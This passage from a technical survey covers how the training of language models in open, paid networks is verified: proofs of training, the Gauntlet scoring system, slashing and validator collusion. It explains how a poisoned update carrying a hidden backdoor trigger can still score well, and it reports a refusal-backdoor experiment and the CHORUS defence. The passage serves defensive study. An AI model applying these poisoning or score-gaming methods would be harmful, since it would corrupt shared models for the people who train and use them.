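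In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. Their method instead has the trainer prove the finished model's loss on test text that an auditor picks. The trainer must commit to the model before the auditor picks the text, so the trainer can't tune the model to it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. As with other tests of a model's performance, a backdoor could go unnoticed.

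*ZKBoost* (2026) gives proofs of training for XGBoost, a simpler model that builds decision trees instead of a neural network. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026) studies interactive proofs for approximate calculations, which might eventually remove the need to convert training into exact arithmetic.

Protected hardware is a faster alternative because the processor can certify what it ran. However, Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one processor.

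| Method | What it checks | Largest model mentioned | Cost | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Every training step | 117 million parameters | Training 20–40% slower, plus a full second run | An auditor able to repeat the run |
| Verde with RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Every training step | 1 billion parameters for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | At least two runs, each 67–374% slower for Llama models | One provider |
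| *TOPLOC* | Generated text | 32 billion parameters, in INTELLECT-2 | As little as a hundredth of the generation time | The validator |
| Full zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | Every training step | VGG-11 | 15–22 minutes per step | Nobody, if the cryptography holds |
| Proof of a model's loss (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | The auditor who chooses the text |

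### Correct work on poisoned data

Methods for checking training show that a model was trained on particular data with particular settings, but not that the data are harmless. If a hospital labels scans of tumours as healthy and then trains exactly as agreed, an auditor who re-runs the job will get the same model, and a zero-knowledge proof of the training will be valid. Publishing hashes of the data beforehand stops the hospital from swapping the scans later, but doesn't help if the labels were wrong from the start.

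Checking the computation protects against a trainer who poisons the data if someone else has fixed the data in advance. In Verde, the client supplies the data, so a provider that adds poisoned examples will get a different result from an honest one. Validators in the all-reduce protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues also know which data each node should use, because a public seed assigns its batch. The order of the data must be fixed too, since Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues showed that an attacker can bias a model just by choosing when to apply certain batches. Checking the computation cannot detect poison that was already in the shared dataset, because every honest node will reproduce its effects exactly.

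Private data are harder to check because outsiders can't inspect them. The survey describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to its data and model, proves that training on the data produced the model, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. For example, an auditor could ask how many scans carry each label and notice that a hospital has reported almost no tumours. Such a count would probably miss a backdoor trigger hidden in a few otherwise ordinary scans.

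## Paying for useful updates in open training networks

Proofs of training check that a participant carried out a prescribed computation. An open training network can instead let people train as they like and pay them for how much their updates improve the model. Payment attracts hardware that few people would lend for free, but it also gives people a reason to cheat even if they don't want to harm the model. An update for Covenant-72B took eight data-centre graphics processors 20 minutes to compute, while copying someone else's update takes almost no computation.

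### How Gauntlet scores updates

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. In each round, participants (peers) upload compressed pseudo-gradients to cloud storage that everyone can read. Validators, who have deposited tokens as a stake, score these updates.

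The main score measures how much an update Δ lowers the loss L of the shared model θ on some text D:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

The trial step β is shorter than a real training step because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. On randomly chosen text, a useful update scores above zero, while noise should score close to zero and a reversed update below zero.

A peer's score varies widely between rounds, even when the peer does nothing differently. The validators therefore pick a few peers at random each round (five in the first run), rank them against one another, and feed the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. In a simulation, a peer that trained on twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, and a peer that had missed three rounds earned a lower rating.

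Because updates are public, a free-rider could download a good one and upload it again before the round closes, or register twice and send the same update under both names. The loss score would rate the copy as highly as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own text. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on it more than on other text, so the validator compares the two scores and keeps a running average:

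μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text),

where γ is between 0 and 1. If an honest peer does better on its assigned text nine times out of ten, μ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copier does better only about half the time, so its μ stays around 0.

Other checks take less compute and look for peers that are late or out of sync. Updates must arrive within a short window and have the right format. Each peer also sends two values from each block of parameters in its model. The validator averages how far these are from its own values and divides the result by the step length. Each round moves every parameter up or down by exactly one step length, so a stale copy with a result of 3 is at least three rounds behind. Peers above 3 fail. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so ten in a row leave a peer with 6% of its previous μ. Keeping an up-to-date copy takes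 little compute compared with training, so this check is better at catching faulty peers than determined cheats.

A peer with a good record could still send one enormous update and ruin the model before the peer's rating fell. The peers therefore scale all updates to the same length before averaging them.

A peer's final score is its rating multiplied by μ. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and pays peers in proportion to the squares. Peers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 would receive 0%, 5%, 19% and 76% of the reward. Squaring encourages people to put all their hardware behind one strong peer instead of registering several weak ones. In the first run, only updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers went into the model.

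### When honest work pays better

Some networks also take a deposit from the people who do the training. Let R be the reward for a piece of work, C the cost of doing it honestly, c the cost of faking it, p the chance of getting caught, and S the stake that a caught cheat loses. Taking a stake in this way is called slashing. An honest participant earns R − C, and a cheat earns (1 − p)R − pS − c on average. Honest work pays better if

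p(R + S) > C − c.

*SEDULity* (2025) and *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) build their incentive conditions from similar terms.

Suppose the reward is 120, honest work costs 100, faking it costs 10, and checks catch 20% of fakes. An honest participant earns 20. Without a stake, a cheat earns 86 on average, so the stake must exceed 330 for honesty to pay better. If checks catch only 5% of fakes, the stake must exceed 1,680, and if they catch more than 75%, no stake is necessary. The Gauntlet paper describes stakes only for validators, so a peer that cheats risks its current and future rewards but no deposit.

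A large stake can drive away honest participants if the checks are sometimes wrong. In the example, with a stake of 400 and a 5% chance of a false accusation, an honest participant loses 6 on average instead of earning 20.

The condition can also fail when the token's price falls, because rewards and stakes lose value while electricity and hardware cost the same. TAO fell 15% in April 2026 when the company behind Covenant-72B said it was leaving Bittensor, then partly recovered, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). With a stake of 400, a fall of that size would cut the honest participant's profit from 20 to 2 and the cheat's from 6 to 3.6, making cheating more profitable.

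The inequality omits anything a cheat gains besides money from the network. If a rival company values damage to the model at 1,000, and the attack works only when nobody detects it, a stake of 400 leaves the attacker with an expected gain of 806. Deterring this attacker would require a stake of more than 4,330. The network can't know what the damage is worth to every attacker, and a stake high enough to deter them all would also exclude most honest participants. Zhao and colleagues call such attackers irrational, although an attacker with a different goal may be rational, and they discuss extra protection against them separately from their incentive guarantee.

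### Results of open runs

The table compares three open runs with two whose operators approved the participants in advance. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending for a short text.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (open) | 1.2 billion | Roughly 100–200 billion | 15 updates used per round | 51.0% on HellaSwag |
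| Covenant-72B (open) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in total, up to 20 updates used per round | 80.6% on HellaSwag |
| Pluralis-8B (open, with admission checks) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributor nodes in total, about 60 at a time | Training loss of 2.41 |
| INTELLECT-1 (approved participants) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes at a time | 70.3% on HellaSwag |
| Consilience, first run (approved participants) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved computing providers | 63.7% on HellaSwag |

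Templar-1B, Gauntlet's first run, matched a conventionally trained model on HellaSwag and learned faster in the first half of training. The conventional run used a fixed 400,000 tokens per peer in each round, but Templar's peers could earn higher scores by processing more, so the comparison doesn't show that the network used data more efficiently.

Covenant-72B also used Gauntlet. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of these updates went into the model, so Gauntlet left out about 31%. Much of this was due to the limit of 20 updates per round, which alone would have excluded at least 4.4 on average. The 31% is therefore a poor measure of how many peers cheated.

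The finished model scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B on the knowledge test MMLU because of a short final training phase on better text. Before that phase, it had scored only 62.5%. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%, but LLaMA-2-70B had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, compared Covenant-72B to a good model from 2023 or 2024. The run shows that strangers can train a large model for pay. It is hard to say how much of this success was due to Gauntlet, because there is no count of attempted attacks and no similar run without scoring.

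Pluralis Research describes its Pluralis-8B training run as open and permissionless, but the company kept control of important parts of the system. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run lasted 40 days, from May to June 2026, and split the model into seven pipeline stages. Contributors worked only on the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, four nodes in each middle stage, and all the nodes that computed averages.

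A central program called the Authorizer decided who could join. It refused 99.98% of 3.3 million requests to join, but 89% of the refusals came when the run was full, and some machines applied thousands of times. Of 612 machines, counted by internet address, 208 got in at least once. These figures do not cover rejected updates.

A central run with the same data and methods covered 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the model's training loss stayed slightly above that run's. A group of mostly consumer graphics processors therefore trained the model nearly as well as a dedicated cluster.

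The run provides less evidence about security. The Authorizer checked that each new node ran unmodified software, but Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis could not directly confirm that an admitted node was doing its work. Their averaging formula is a plain mean, which does not protect against a contributor who gets past the software check.

### Lazy and colluding validators

Paying for updates also requires validators who score them honestly. Bittensor takes the stake-weighted median of validators' scores and pays validators more the closer their scores are to it. A lazy validator can therefore earn its reward by copying others' published scores. To prevent this, Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* recommends a commit-reveal scheme, in which validators first publish only a hash of their scores and reveal the scores later. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024)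 finds that the delay can make copying unattractive under suitable conditions. The delay will do little if the peers' ranking barely changes in the meantime, because old scores are then almost as good as new ones.

*DICE* (2026), a system for paying people to customise existing models, also uses commit-reveal to stop validators from copying one another. But commit-reveal can't stop validators from agreeing on their scores in private, and *DICE* assumes that more than two thirds of validators are honest.

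Colluding validators can set the weighted median once they hold more than half the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) studied 64 Bittensor subnets, which are separate markets for particular AI tasks. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. A very small group can therefore hold a majority of the stake, although the number of people may differ from the number of wallets, and the data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

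Slashing does not solve this problem. *PolyLink* (2025), a network that pays for running models rather than training them, takes stake from validators whose scores stray from the median. If colluders control the median, this rule punishes honest validators. *PoGO* (2025) slashes participants who exaggerate how much they reduced the loss, but acknowledges that it cannot guarantee security if most validators are dishonest.

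Gauntlet's first version relied even more heavily on one party. Only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of the 15 best peers and the copies of the model that newcomers downloaded. A dishonest validator in that position could have left out good updates or given newcomers a corrupted model. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could share these tasks among validators.

Participants can also disagree about who controls the payments. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, it accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its subnet's token payments. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves denies having the power to do so.

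### Gaming the score

Participants can also look for ways to score well with little work. Gauntlet's test for copying records only whether an update does better on the assigned text, not by how much. A peer might therefore pass by copying a good update and training it briefly on its assigned text, which takes a fraction of the work of honest training.

A peer can also exploit the payment formula by registering a second identity with a very low score. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, suppose the peer with a score of 2 registers another identity that scores 0. The formula now subtracts 0 instead of 1 from every score, which raises the share of the peer's original identity from 5% to 10%, even though the peer has done no more useful work. This is profitable if registration is cheap and no other peer already scores that low.

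Simpler payment rules can be easier to exploit. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) tested a privacy-preserving scheme that pays the same amount to every client whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Thirty clients trained a small digit classifier, and two of them sent random noise. Late in training, these two passed the threshold and earned as much as the honest clients. A version that paid according to the score continued to penalise them.

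### Useful updates with a backdoor

An update can improve the model and still contain a backdoor. Suppose honest training lowers the loss on random text by 0.030, and adding a backdoor raises it by 0.002. The poisoned update scores 0.028, so it ranks above an honest update from a slower machine that scores 0.020. The validator's text is unlikely to contain the secret trigger, so the score is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker has also trained on its assigned text, so it passes the copying test and the network would pay it for the poisoned update. Scaling limits the attacker's contribution to one fifteenth of the average in each round, but the attacker can contribute again in later rounds. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that its scores don't detect, and their simulations did not include backdoors.

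Tests on smaller models show why delay is dangerous. In one refusal-backdoor experiment in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, one of the 16 nodes was an attacker. The honest nodes' models behaved almost normally for the first twelve rounds, but by the end the worst-affected model refused up to 78% of prompts containing the trigger.

The paper's defence, CHORUS, tests a neighbour's add-on module in two ways. In one test, a node shows the module an example refusal and measures how often the module copies it, which backdoored modules do much more often than clean ones. In the other, the node looks for refusal phrases that the module may have memorised. In the main experiment, the tests missed 10% and 8% of the poisoned modules when used separately, but none when combined. Across all settings, CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest modules.

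Paid validators could run similar tests before accepting an update, but CHORUS looks only for refusals. They would need a different test to detect a backdoor that made a model write insecure code. CHORUS also works with models that already follow instructions, so it would need changes before it could protect a run that trains a model from scratch, as Covenant-72B did.
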